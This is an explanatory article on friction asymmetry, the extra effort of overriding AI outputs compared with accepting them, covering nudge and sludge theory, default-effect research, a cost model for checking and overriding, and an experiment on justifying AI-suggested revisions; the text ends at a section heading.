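# Friction asymmetry between accepting and overriding AI outputs

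## What friction asymmetry is and where the idea comes from

Friction asymmetry is the difference in effort between accepting a proposal and overriding it. In AI tools, the proposal may be a drafted text, a recommended decision or an agent's plan of action, and accepting it usually takes less effort. The idea comes from behavioural science, which studies, among other things, how small demands on people's time and attention influence their choices.

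An email reply is enough to show the gap. Suppose that a customer asks to move a delivery from Tuesday to Thursday, and that the company's email program offers the clerk a ready answer from a language model: Thursday is fine, and the driver will ring beforehand. To send this answer, the clerk

- opens the message
- presses Send

To change it, the clerk

- reads the customer's message and the draft closely enough to see that the draft makes a promise
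- opens another program and looks up Thursday's route
- decides what to offer instead, if Thursday is full
- clicks into the draft, deletes the wrong sentence and types a new one
- rereads the rest, since the line about the driver may no longer hold
- presses Send

Discarding the draft takes a single click, but then the customer still has no answer and the clerk faces an empty box.

Friction is the time, effort, attention or discomfort involved in taking an action. Accepting an AI output means letting it take effect unchanged, and overriding it means editing, rejecting, replacing or undoing it. Friction asymmetry exists when one of these involves much more friction for the user than the other. Accepting can be the harder option, for example when a firm requires two signatures before anyone follows an AI recommendation.

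A clerk who presses Send on an AI draft isn't necessarily being careless. The draft may be right, or the clerk may have good reason to trust it. But sending the draft also takes less effort than overriding it, and it is hard to tell how much that difference influences the clerk's choice.

### Defaults, nudges and sludge

A default is the outcome that follows if a person does nothing, or does only the minimum the screen requires. The definition includes the second case to cover AI tools. A drafted reply to a customer has no effect until a clerk sends it, so it is a default only because clicking Send is the least the clerk can do to answer the customer.

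Defaults are the best-known kind of nudge, a design that makes one option easier or more likely without forbidding the others. The economist Richard Thaler and the law professor Cass Sunstein popularized the word in their 2008 book *Nudge*. In the editorial *Nudge, not sludge* (Thaler, 2018), Thaler gave the example of satellite navigation, where the driver picks the destination, the app offers routes, and the driver is free to take a detour. An AI recommendation is similar, but overriding it can take more effort than turning a steering wheel.

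In the same editorial, Thaler called the opposite "sludge". He described it as "nudging for evil", which makes wise decisions and prosocial activity more difficult. Common examples are rebates that customers can claim only by post and subscriptions that take one click to start and a long phone call to end. This kind of subscription is already a friction asymmetry that favors the company.

Researchers agree on the stock examples of sludge but not on its definition. Newall (2022), in *What is sludge?*, compared the rival definitions and found that they differ on whether sludge has to be excessive and whether it has to do harm. Sunstein's 2021 book treats sludge as friction that separates people from what they want. Most of its examples are plainly excessive, but Sunstein allows that some sludge helps people by slowing an impulsive act. Elsewhere he uses the word only for excessive or unjustified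 friction, so an "are you sure?" box before an angry email counts as a helpful nudge instead. Shahab and Lades, and separately Soman and colleagues, count only excessive friction that blocks an action from which the person would benefit. Frolov (2026), in *Sludge, transaction benefits, and cognitive institutions*, drops both conditions, so friction can be justified, even beneficial, and still be sludge.

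Newall himself defines sludge by harm rather than friction. He wants the term to mirror "nudge" and cover any technique that leaves people worse off by their own judgement. His best example comes from online gambling, where sites let customers cap their own deposits but offered a drop-down list with suggested limits of up to £100,000 a month. When the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that began inside the British government, replaced the list with an empty box, the average limit fell by 40%. The list had led people to set higher limits by showing them large numbers, without making lower limits any harder to choose. An AI draft also shows people an answer before they have thought of their own, so they may accept it partly for reasons that have nothing to do with effort.

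Definitions of sludge also differ on intent. Thaler told Quartz, for its article *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, that sludge has two defining characteristics, "Friction and bad intentions". Sunstein holds that institutions often impose sludge without meaning to. For AI tools, this is probably the most consequential disagreement. A designer who makes the Send button large and hides the editing option may only want to save people time, and by Thaler's definition the result would not be sludge, no matter how many wrong emails went out.

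It is safer, then, to separate measuring the asymmetry from judging it. Anyone can time how long it takes to accept or override an AI output. Calling the difference sludge, meaning excessive or unjustified friction that keeps people from a choice they would otherwise make, also requires an argument about what the friction is for. Sunstein's proposal that organisations carry out "sludge audits" of their own procedures combines measurement and judgement.

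### Easing one option burdens the rest

Mills's *Nudge/sludge symmetry* (2020) defines a nudge as something that lowers the friction of an option relative to the alternatives, and sludge as something that raises it. Nudging people toward one option therefore always adds sludge to the others. A supermarket that moves fruit to the front of the shop makes the crisps relatively harder to reach. By this definition, the drafting feature adds sludge to writing a reply from scratch, even though that takes the clerk exactly as long as it did before. Most definitions would not count this as sludge.

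Applied to AI tools, the thesis means that adding a one-click Accept button creates a friction asymmetry, even if overriding is no harder than before. This seems right as a claim about behaviour, since people feel the difference in effort when they choose between options. It is much less useful for assigning blame, because it makes every convenience sludge for something else. As Newall points out, treating nudge and sludge as symmetrical also drops the original idea that nudges leave people better off. A cigarette warning is sludge on Mills's terms, even though it may help a smoker quit. Mills addresses this by adding labels, "Pareto" for a nudge or sludge that raises the person's welfare and "rent-seeking" for one that lowers it. Newall suspects that these labels matter more for practical policy than the words "nudge" and "sludge".

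Mills also divides friction into hedonic, social and obscurant kinds, and each has an easy counterpart in AI products.

Hedonic friction is unpleasantness, such as the disgust that a picture on a cigarette packet provokes. A writing assistant imposes it if it warns users, each time they reject a suggestion, that the text may now contain errors. Social friction comes from other people and what they may think. If a hiring tool ranks applicants and shows the whole team which recruiter departed from the ranking, that recruiter may face colleagues' disapproval, even if the tool makes departing easy. Obscurant friction hides or muddles an option, as when the approval box of an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in several steps) has a large Approve button but puts "edit the plan" in a menu behind three dots. Of these three AI examples, a count of clicks would detect only the hidden menu.

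### Why people stay with defaults

Behavioural scientists usually give three explanations for why people tend to stick with a default, and Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011) tried to measure the relative strength of each in *Partitioning Default Effects*.

One explanation for why people keep the default is that it spares them effort, both in responding (forms, stamps, clicks) and in deciding what they want. Another is implied endorsement, where people take the preselected option as advice from whoever set up the choice. The third is reference dependence. People judge other options against the default, so leaving it means giving something up, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size.

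Friction is only the effort of overriding a default. A default can also act as an endorsement, which changes what people believe about an option, or as a reference point, which changes how they value it. Both effects would remain if overriding took no effort. So a high acceptance rate for AI drafts is not by itself evidence of friction, even where the draft clearly acts as a default.

Experiments by Dinner and colleagues show that a default can affect choices even when there is almost no friction. Participants imagined that a contractor had renovated their home and fitted either cheap, inefficient incandescent bulbs or expensive, efficient fluorescent ones, and that he offered to swap them at no extra cost. In the first experiment, which had 190 participants after exclusions, 43.8% chose incandescent bulbs when those were already in place, compared with 20.2% when fluorescent bulbs were.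 Participants also rated whether they had chosen an option because it was easier or because the contractor seemed to want it, but neither rating predicted who took the default.

The thoughts that participants had written down beforehand did predict their choice. The proposed explanation is Query Theory, which holds that people search their memory for reasons one question at a time and find the most answers to the first question. A default seems to make people consider its merits first. Among people whose thoughts leaned towards fluorescent bulbs, 6.2% chose incandescent ones, compared with 53.6% of the rest. Some of this may be circular, since a person who already prefers a bulb will list reasons for it. Because the swap was free and imaginary, the experiment shows that defaults can influence choices without friction, but it provides little evidence about what happens when leaving the default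 is hard work.

The same difficulty affects the largest summary of the evidence. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons between people who had to opt out and people who had to opt in, drawn from 35 articles with 73,675 participants. The opt-out default raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), and by about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The effects varied very widely, and sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, ten were not significant and two were significantly negative. A designer therefore has little idea in advance how strongly a default will work.

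To find out why the effects varied, two coders rated how strongly each of the three explanations applied to each study's design. Defaults had larger effects where endorsement was stronger and where the default looked like the status quo, although the second link weakened under a stricter calculation. Ease was not significantly related to effect size (coefficient = −0.05, p = 0.75).

Jachimowicz and colleagues advise against relying on that last result as evidence that friction is unimportant. The coders' ratings were rough, and hardly any of the studies deliberately varied how hard it was to leave the default. As an example of the missing variation, they cite Chile, which first let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement. AI products also vary in how hard it is to reject an output, from dismissing a code suggestion with a single keystroke to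 filling in a form with reasons. The classic literature on defaults contains little about the effect of such differences.

White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, cites an organ-donation study in which 82% of people agreed to donate when donation was the default, 42% when it was not, and 79% when there was no default and everyone had to choose. Nearly all of the 40-point difference comes from the no-donation default lowering agreement, and very little from the donation default raising it. Without a condition that has no preselected answer, researchers testing AI drafts could likewise attribute a difference to the wrong default. White also notes that recent work has found smaller and less consistent default effects than the early studies did.

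The evidence on nudges in general is more disputed. A meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues put their average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. Bakdash and Marusich, in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, argued that this was too high, and Maier and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.04 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results. The research blog Data Colada rejected both averages, arguing that the studies behind them are too different to average. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) likewise objects to presenting the average as the key finding. None of these figures is specific to defaults or to AI, but the dispute is a good reason to doubt that an effect size from pensions or organ donation can be applied to an Accept button.

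### What it costs to override

The clerk's second list mixed several kinds of work. Separating them is useful because a designer can reduce some with a better button but can do little about others.

To override an output, the user first has to notice that it might be wrong, then check whether it is, and then produce an alternative. Entering the alternative takes clicks, menus and typing. In some workplaces the user must also justify the override, often in writing. If the override turns out badly, the user may be blamed for it, whereas a mistake made by following the tool would have been easier to excuse.

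In practice, checking adds more friction to overriding than to accepting, although a careful person checks before accepting too. People can accept an output without checking it, but they cannot correct a wrong date, for example, without finding the right one. They can also reject an output without checking it, which takes little effort if they don't need the output.

The weight of each cost depends on what the AI tool proposes:

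| Cost | Drafted text | Recommendation | Agent's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Reading all of it, when fluent prose makes errors easy to miss | Having a view of one's own to set against it | Foreseeing what the steps will do |
| Checking | Comparing it with facts or source documents | Going back to the case, often without seeing the tool's reasons | Reading commands or code, sometimes running them |
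| Producing an alternative | Rewriting a phrase or the whole | Often just picking the other option | Writing another plan or doing the task by hand |
| Operating the interface | Deleting and typing | Finding the other button | Refusing, correcting, or undoing finished steps |
| Justifying | Seldom necessary | Common where an organisation keeps records | Mostly telling the agent what to do instead |
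| Bearing blame | Small, since the user signs the text either way | Potentially large, if the tool was right | Blame for delay, or for damage after approval |

Most of the effort of overriding an AI-written draft goes into reading and rewriting it. When an AI recommends granting or refusing a loan, the loan officer can easily choose the other answer, but is deterred by having to check the case beforehand and explain the decision afterwards. With agent plans, the extra effort can come after the choice. An agent may show a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow one action before the agent takes it. Yes and No can be equally easy to press, but Yes moves the task forward, while No leaves the user to work out another way. If the user allows many actions at once (batch acceptance), overriding a single one may become much harder, because later steps will by then depend on it.

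These categories resemble older ones in economics. Frolov describes how Shahab and Lades divide the burdens of sludge into search and information costs, bargaining and decision costs, and policing and enforcement costs, and add psychological costs. Noticing and checking belong under search, and blame is largely psychological. Frolov argues that researchers focus too narrowly on the immediate setting of a choice and neglect the rules and institutions around it. Justification and blame support his argument. A freelancer and a bank employee may press the same Reject button, but the employee's manager reads a report of every rejection, which redesigning the button won't change.

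### Automation bias and trust

Automation bias, a related idea, is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without enough independent checking. It describes how a person behaves, while friction asymmetry describes the situation the person is in. The situation may be one cause of the behaviour, since people will probably check less when checking takes ten minutes and accepting takes a second. But automation bias can also appear when checking is quick, for instance because the tool has been right for months and people have started paying less attention.

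Trust is a belief that the output, or whatever produced it, is likely to be good. It overlaps with the endorsement explanation of defaults, and Jachimowicz and colleagues mention a study in which defaults had less effect when people distrusted whoever had set them. Trust can also be well founded. Friction can operate without either trust or inattention, as when the clerk reads the draft, sees that Thursday is doubtful, and sends it anyway because she has forty more messages to answer. She doesn't trust the draft, but fixing it would take more effort than she is willing to make.

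In a usage log, her click looks the same as that of a colleague who checked the route and found it free. Researchers can separate the explanations by keeping the drafts and the tool's reputation fixed while varying the steps needed to change a draft, or by keeping the steps fixed while varying what people hear about the tool's accuracy. They also have to plant errors in some of the drafts, because a lower acceptance rate may only mean that people are rejecting good drafts along with bad ones. The better measure is selective acceptance, which means accepting sound outputs and overriding flawed ones. Even then, it may not be possible to separate the effect of friction from the effect of trust. A clerk who trusts the tool completely will send the draft however easy it is to edit, and one who is sure the draft is wrong may fix it even if that takes many steps, so the difference in effort should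 matter most to people who are in doubt.

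## A cost model of accepting, checking and overriding

A person who doubts an AI output has to weigh the trouble of overriding it against the trouble a mistake would cause. Simple arithmetic shows how much doubt makes overriding worthwhile, and what happens when a designer or employer changes the amount of trouble on either side. The two rules below are an illustration rather than a published result, though several published models have similar parts. The benefits office in the examples is also hypothetical.

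### When overriding is worth the effort

Suppose an AI tool in a benefits office proposes a monthly payment for each claimant. Accepting the amount takes the official 2 seconds. Overriding it takes her 180, because she has to work out the right amount and enter it. If she accepts a wrong amount, she will later spend 1,800 seconds (half an hour) reopening the file, recalculating and writing to the claimant. Measuring everything in seconds makes accepting, overriding and correcting easy to compare. *Sludge and transaction costs* (Shahab and Lades, 2021) describes a similar method, in which economists multiply people's time by an hourly rate.

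The cost gap *k* is the cost of overriding minus the cost of accepting, here 178 seconds. Let *L* be the loss that the official bears from a wrong output, and *q* the chance, as she sees it, that this particular output is wrong. Accepting costs her 2 seconds plus an expected loss of *q* × *L*. Overriding costs her 2 seconds plus *k*, assuming that she always gets the amount right. She therefore gains from overriding only if

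*q* > *k* / *L*

With these numbers, the threshold is 178 / 1,800, or 9.9%, so she should let a payment through if she thinks there is a 5% chance that it is wrong, and correct it if she thinks the chance is 15%.

The threshold depends on the gap relative to the loss, so the same three minutes of extra work can matter a lot or hardly at all. If the official lost an eight-hour day to a wrong payment, the threshold would fall to 0.6%. An official who still accepted payments she thought doubtful would need a reason other than the effort of changing them.

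The assumption that overriding always fixes the error is optimistic. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a choice between two actions, such as a judge jailing or releasing a defendant, after an algorithm recommends one. In one version, any departure from the recommendation has a fixed cost *k*, and a needless departure also does harm. The threshold for overriding is *k* / *L* if that harm is zero and (*k* + *F*) / (*L* + *F*) if it is *F*.

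Suppose that wrongly changing a correct payment also takes 1,800 seconds of the official's time. The threshold rises to 54.9%, but friction accounts for only 4.9 points of that, since she would want to be at least 50% sure the payment was wrong even if overriding took no extra effort. Some reluctance to override that looks like an effect of friction may be a reasonable fear of making things worse.

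### Asking for a reason

The office manager now wants a written reason for every override, which takes 300 seconds to write. The gap grows to 478 seconds and the threshold to 26.6%, so the official will accept an amount she thinks has a one-in-four chance of being wrong.

If the manager also asks for a reason for accepting, the two additions cancel out. Accepting takes 302 seconds, overriding takes 480, and the threshold returns to 9.9%. But every case takes five minutes longer than it would with no reasons required, which adds up to 83 hours over 1,000 cases.

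The two-sided requirement is hard to justify if the only aim is to treat the two choices equally. Under the one-sided requirement, the official loses nothing when she is confident in the output. When she isn't, her expected loss is never more than 300 seconds, because she can always write the reason and override. The two-sided requirement takes 300 seconds every time, so it needs some other benefit to be worthwhile, such as making officials think harder before they choose (which experimenters have tested) or protecting people other than the official.

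Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a related trade-off in retirement saving. A large American firm required new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join its savings plan. In November 1997 the firm replaced the form with a telephone line, and anyone who didn't call stayed out of the plan. Three months after they were hired, 69% of the employees who had to choose were enrolled, compared with 41% of those hired a year later under the telephone system. The later group took 30 months to reach the earlier group's three-month level.

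The deadline doesn't seem to have made people choose carelessly. After Carroll and colleagues controlled for age, sex, marital status and pay, savings rates varied less in the group that had to choose. Other plan features changed at the same time as the form, but mostly in ways that should have made joining more attractive to the later group.

Carroll and colleagues also modeled when a forced choice is better than a default. In their model, leaving the default is harder in some periods than in others, because some weeks are busier. The loss from staying grows with the square of the distance between the default savings rate and the rate that suits the employee. Waiting for a quiet week can be sensible, but people who give too much weight to the present wait too long. The worst-off employees can then be those for whom the default is moderately wrong, because people change a very wrong default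 at once.

When people's needs are similar and they procrastinate little, the best policy in this model is a default in the middle of the range. When needs differ more, a default nearer one end can be better, because the people furthest from it then act quickly. When people procrastinate a lot, forcing everyone to choose is best even if needs differ only a little.

This adds time as a factor to the *k* / *L* rule, which treats overriding as a single decision. It applies best to AI outputs that stay in force until someone changes them, and less well to an email that goes out once. If the tool puts a claimant in a slightly wrong category, the error might stay in the file for years, while an official would fix an absurd category the same day.

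The case for a forced choice also depends on who knows more. Carroll and colleagues think that employees know their savings needs fairly well, but that many choose investments badly and would do better with a good default. Similarly, an official who knows less about a type of claim than the AI tool does may gain little from having to decide without it.

A manager could instead add friction only to accepting. If the official must wait 60 seconds before accepting, the gap shrinks to 118 seconds and the threshold to 6.6%. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) sorts reasons for deliberately adding friction by whether it restrains people or prompts them to act, and by whether it serves an existing goal or opens up new possibilities. The four resulting groups cover self-control, interrupting automatic behavior, prompting action and allowing exploration.

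The paper's AI examples affect costs in quite different ways. Tesla's Autosteer requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, so relying on it takes more effort. ChatGPT's reminder to verify information adds almost no effort, so it can work only by making users more doubtful. Grammarly's highlighting of gendered pronouns makes a possible mistake easier to notice. The framework has no equations and the paper doesn't test it, so it is more useful for thinking of designs than for predicting which will work.

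These changes to the gap don't make the official better at telling good outputs from bad ones. With a threshold of 6.6%, she will override some payments that she thinks are 93% likely to be right. She needs better information about each case to become more selective.

### When checking is worth the effort

The official can get that information by checking. Suppose a check takes *c* = 30 seconds, catches an error with probability *d* = 0.8 if there is one, and never flags a correct output. Let *p* be the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong.

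If the official would otherwise accept without looking, a check helps her only when the output is wrong and she finds the error, which happens in *p* × *d* of cases. Each time, she avoids the loss *L* but pays *k* to override. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if

*p* × *d* × (*L* − *k*) > *c*

At an error rate of 5%, a 30-second check saves her 65 seconds on average, more than the check takes. At 2% it saves only 26 seconds, so she would lose time by checking. The break-even point is an error rate of about 2.3%.

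The cost gap therefore discourages checking as well as overriding, because finding an error is less useful when fixing it takes more work. The effect is small in this example, where even the 300-second reason raises the break-even point only to 2.8%. It becomes severe as the gap approaches the loss, and once *k* is larger than *L*, even a check that takes no time is useless to the official. The effect reverses if the tool is so bad that she would otherwise override everything without checking. Checking then saves her from overriding good outputs needlessly, and a larger gap gives her more reason to check.

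Other recent models include the same costs. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker chooses whether to give a task to an AI and how deeply to verify the result, and has to redo the task after finding an error. Deeper verification takes more work, since obvious mistakes are quick to spot but others require an independent calculation or an expert's opinion. The paper finds that sharp shifts in behaviour are a general feature of delegation when verification is costly. In the benefits office, a small fall in the error rate can likewise take the official from checking every case to checking none.

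*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for automated pipelines. A stronger check is worth using only if its extra cost is no more than the loss from an error, times the chance that an inherited error is present, times the increase in the chance of detecting it. The paper warns against applying this rule one step at a time when each step's output feeds into the next, because checking also changes how many errors later steps inherit. Someone who approves an agent's plan step by step has the same problem, and a check on the first step is probably worth more than the simple rule implies.

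There is some experimental evidence that people weigh costs like this. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the costs and benefits of engaging with a task against those of relying on the AI. They described this in words rather than a formula and tested it in five studies with 731 participants. Participants saw mazes with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of the exits. The AI was normally right 80% of the time, and the main outcome was how often people accepted its wrong suggestions.

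When people saw only the AI's suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on small ones (10 by 10). In some conditions the AI also drew its path on the maze, so a wrong answer appeared as a line through a wall. The drawn path made no clear difference on the small mazes, or on the medium ones, where Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help. On mazes of 50 by 50, which were much harder to solve alone, it reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted.

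The form of the explanation mattered too. Listing the path in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, the reward was 100 credits, worth 10 cents, and participants gave up about 19 more credits for help from the drawn path than from the written one.

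These results support the checking rule's predictions about *c* and *L* but provide less evidence about *k*. Choosing a different exit took the same click as choosing the AI's, so most of the cost of overriding lay in finding the right exit. None of the studies varied that cost separately. The stakes were also low, and the drawn paths always showed exactly where the AI had gone wrong, which few real explanations do.

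Quick checking also makes many AI tools worth buying. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that a tool can pay for itself in a regulated firm even if staff review everything, provided that reviewing an output takes much less time than producing it, as when the tool copies fields from a document. The tool doesn't pay for itself if checking takes nearly as long as deciding. If a check in the benefits office took 170 seconds instead of 30, an official who checked everything would save almost no time, and an official who wanted to save time would have to accept payments without checking them.

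### More reliable tools, less checking

Suppose the tool's error rate falls from 5% to 2%. Before the improvement, 50 of every 1,000 payments were wrong. The official checked every payment and caught 40 of the errors, so 10 wrong payments went out. Now only 20 are wrong, but checking would take her more time than it saves, so she stops checking and all 20 go out, twice as many as before. By her own accounting she is still better off, because her average time per case, including later repairs, falls from 57 seconds to 38.

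The jump is exaggerated because this official can only check fully or not at all. Suppose instead that she can stop checking at any time, that each extra second finds the same fraction of the remaining errors, and that the first 30 seconds find 80% of all errors. She should stop when another second of checking would save her less than a second of later work, which happens when about 1.15% of all payments still contain an undetected error. That takes 27 seconds if the tool's error rate is 5% and 10 seconds if it is 2%, but the same share of all payments goes through with an error in both cases. If she must spend 300 seconds giving a reason for each override, that share rises to 1.4%.

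*Counting the Bandages* (2026) makes this prediction with a more general model. Above a certain threshold, workers who judge the error rate correctly will check less as the AI makes fewer errors, and the number of errors that escape will not fall. Making outputs easier to verify, for example with sources or tests, should reduce both escaped errors and total time, while greater accuracy alone should mainly save time. The paper also predicts that people who trust an AI too much will work faster but do worse work. It tests some of its predictions on AI reviewers, but not the one about escaped errors, so whether human officials behave this way remains open.

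### Losses that other people bear

So far the official has borne the whole loss from each mistake. If she instead spends only three minutes forwarding the complaint, while the claimant and an appeals team spend the other 27, she bears a tenth of it. Her *L* falls to 180 seconds and her threshold rises to 98.9%, so correcting a payment is worth her time only if she is almost certain it is wrong.

Checking also stops being worthwhile for her. With a 5% error rate, checking 1,000 cases and correcting the errors found would take her a little over ten hours. It would prevent 20 hours of work in total, but only two of them would be hers. It is therefore rational for her to accept everything, even though this creates more work overall. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* allows for this conflict by calculating the worker's benefit separately from the institution's.

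If the manager also requires a written reason for overrides, the 478-second gap is larger than the official's whole share of the loss, so she will accept a payment even if she knows it is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess get the same result in their version with a fixed cost for any departure from the recommendation. They find this version less realistic for the judges and doctors they have in mind, but think it describes cases where a designer imposes a cost whatever the outcome, as a mandatory form does.

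In their main model, departing from a recommendation carries an extra penalty only if it turns out to be a mistake. The penalty could come from an audit, or from loss aversion if people judge outcomes against what the recommendation would have given them. A judge who assigns a loss of 1 unit to jailing a harmless defendant and 4 to releasing a dangerous one will release anyone whose risk she puts at 20% or less. If a release that goes wrong after the algorithm recommended jail carries a penalty of another 5 units, her limit falls to 10%, and she jails a defendant whose risk she puts at 15%. A judge who is certain of the outcome is unaffected, because she expects no mistake and so no penalty.

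An override form and the fear of blame can therefore produce similar acceptance rates in doubtful cases but different ones in clear cases. Shortening the form makes overriding easier but doesn't reduce the fear of blame. McLaughlin and Spiess show that people who fear blame can make worse decisions with a recommendation than without one, because they stop acting on information that only they have. They suggest sometimes withholding the algorithm's recommendation when it is uncertain. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate any of these costs from data.

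Pressure to follow the AI can also protect other people. McLaughlin and Spiess note that if the judge's priorities differ from those of the institution that designed the tool, a penalty for overriding may improve decisions by bringing them closer to the institution's aims. For example, an official who habitually underpays a certain group of claimants might treat them better if overriding were harder. Whether the friction is excessive then depends on whose losses the designer counts and how good the official's judgement is compared with the tool's.

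### What the model leaves out

Both rules assume that the official compares costs. After accepting a hundred payments in a row, she may press the button out of habit. Carroll and colleagues recognise a similar problem in their model. Employees can go for long periods without thinking about their savings plan, so a reminder might be enough to make them act. A reminder doesn't change the cost gap, so if it led officials to correct many more payments, the gap would be a poor explanation for their earlier behaviour.

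Fatigue is easier to include in principle, because a 30-second check may feel like several minutes to a tired official. But timing the check with a stopwatch would not capture that difference, or hedonic and social friction.

*Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults* also describes how people read a default as an endorsement. This effect would enter the override rule through *q*, because the official may assume that her office would not have bought a bad tool. That makes it hard to infer the gap from what people accept. An official with a 178-second gap will accept a payment that she thinks has a 5% chance of being wrong, and one with a 478-second gap will accept the same payment even if she thinks the chance is 20%.

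## Experiments that make accepting an AI output more effortful

Researchers have added steps before people can accept an AI output, such as writing a reason, waiting, clicking twice or typing the output by hand. In the most informative experiments, researchers also plant errors to see whether people become more selective.

### Giving a reason for every decision

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, run in a data science course at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using educational data to test their position in a debate about teaching. GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions to each proposal, and the students decided which ones the model should carry out.

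Four of the eight suggestions were deliberately flawed. One offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended an irrelevant data source. A third drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and the last proposed putting the hypothesis after a long background, which is the wrong structure for a proposal. The other four gave sound advice on theory, data, analysis and writing. The lead author checked a random tenth of the output and found that 147 of 152 suggestions were as intended.

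Every student saw all eight suggestions at once, with a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes. Tao and colleagues randomly assigned the students to one of three ways of responding:

- The batch group chose between accepting all, rejecting all and accepting some.
- The item-by-item group accepted or rejected each suggestion separately.
- The justification group did the same, but also wrote a brief reason for each decision, whether they accepted or rejected.

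| Group | Students | Accepted all eight | Acceptance of flawed suggestions | Acceptance of sound suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 62 | 32.3% | No usable data | No usable data |
| Item by item | 65 | 30.8% | 65% | 81% |
| Item by item with reasons | 64 | 15.6% | 41% | 86% |

The batch group has two blanks because of a configuration error. Students who chose "some" couldn't select more than one suggestion, so only the first choice between all, none and some is valid. The main comparison is therefore between the other two groups, which had 129 students combined.

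Students who had to give reasons accepted fewer flawed suggestions, and the drop was statistically significant for each of the four flaws. They accepted slightly more sound suggestions, but that difference was not significant. The gap between the acceptance rates for sound and flawed suggestions, a simple measure of selectivity, grew from 16 to 45 percentage points.

The justification group also had half as many students who accepted everything, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.068 against the item-by-item group and 0.050 against the batch group). This difference can't account for the whole effect, because among the other students, those who didn't have to give reasons still accepted about 49% of the flawed suggestions, compared with about 30% for those who did.

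Students who accepted all eight suggestions finished faster than those who rejected at least one. The median times were 53 and 121 seconds in the item-by-item group, and 123 and 297 seconds in the justification group. Among students who rejected at least one suggestion, giving reasons therefore added about three minutes, or 22 seconds per suggestion.

The average student accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion. That seems worth three minutes, but it depends on how common flaws are. Tao and colleagues made half of the suggestions flawed to observe enough mistakes in one session, and they note that current models produce far fewer. If only one suggestion in eight were flawed, and reasons cut its acceptance by the same 24 points, it would take about 12 minutes to avoid accepting one flawed suggestion.

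Many of the reasons students gave were superficial. Students who accepted a flawed suggestion most often justified it with vague praise, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others appealed to a general rule, such as that extra evidence is always nice to have, without asking whether this evidence was real. Some wrote "Not really necessary" about every flawed suggestion.

Even students who correctly rejected a suggestion often did so for reasons that had little to do with its flaw. Among those who rejected the suggestion with the fictitious references, 24 said the theory contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 questioned whether the theory was true. A few of the 14 tried to look up the theory or the journal, while others relied on what they already knew about learning. Tao and colleagues count a rejection as correct whatever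 the reason, and they didn't assess whether the revised proposals were better.

### Why the reasons probably worked

Comparing the batch and item-by-item groups provides a small test of the effort gap. With a batch choice, accepting everything takes one click, while picking out the good suggestions takes several. With item-by-item choices, accepting all eight takes as many clicks as rejecting all eight. Tao and colleagues expected item-by-item choices to reduce wholesale acceptance, but it barely changed. They concluded that having to put reasoning into words helps, but adding clicks doesn't.

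The groups are too small to prove that clicks make no difference. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from an 18-point fall to a 15-point rise. Clicking was also a small part of the work in both groups. Most of the effort of being selective is in reading eight suggestions and comparing each with the proposal, which takes just as long with separate buttons.

Having to give reasons, by contrast, added effort to both accepting and overriding. This should leave the difference in effort between them unchanged, as it did when officials in the benefits office had to justify acceptances as well as overrides. If only that difference mattered, the students would have made the same choices as before, but more slowly.

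This assumes that both kinds of reason took equal effort. If rejecting was harder to justify, because students felt they had to name a fault, then the gap grew and they should have accepted more flawed suggestions, but they accepted fewer. If accepting was harder to justify, the gap shrank. That could explain the results if students already had doubts about the flawed suggestions and almost none about the sound ones. But accepting can't have been very hard to justify, since "worth adding" was enough.

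Asking students for reasons may also have made them suspicious of suggestions in general. Tao and colleagues doubt that this explains the effect, since it should also have reduced acceptance of sound suggestions. However, a modest reduction can't be ruled out, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds of accepting a sound suggestion runs from 26% lower to about three times as high.

Another possibility is that the extra time spent on the task, rather than giving reasons, made students more selective. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Students who gave reasons and still accepted everything took about as long as the more selective students who gave none (123 and 121 seconds). This suggests that two minutes on the task was not enough to make people selective, at least when they spent much of it typing. It is weak evidence, because the comparison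 groups students by what they chose to do.

The best explanation is probably that students checked more. A student who must write something about each suggestion has to read at least part of it, whatever she decides, and then needs little extra effort to ask whether it suits her proposal. The requirement therefore reduces the extra effort of checking, but doesn't change the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting. It doesn't make harder checks easier, such as finding out whether a cited journal exists, which may be why students still accepted so many flawed suggestions.

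Tao and colleagues suggest testing this with a group that must write something equally long without evaluating the suggestions. Another useful experiment would have one group justify only acceptances and another only rejections, as some offices require for overrides. If the difference in effort itself affects acceptance, the group that justifies rejections should accept more suggestions than the group that justifies acceptances.

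### Thinking before seeing the answer

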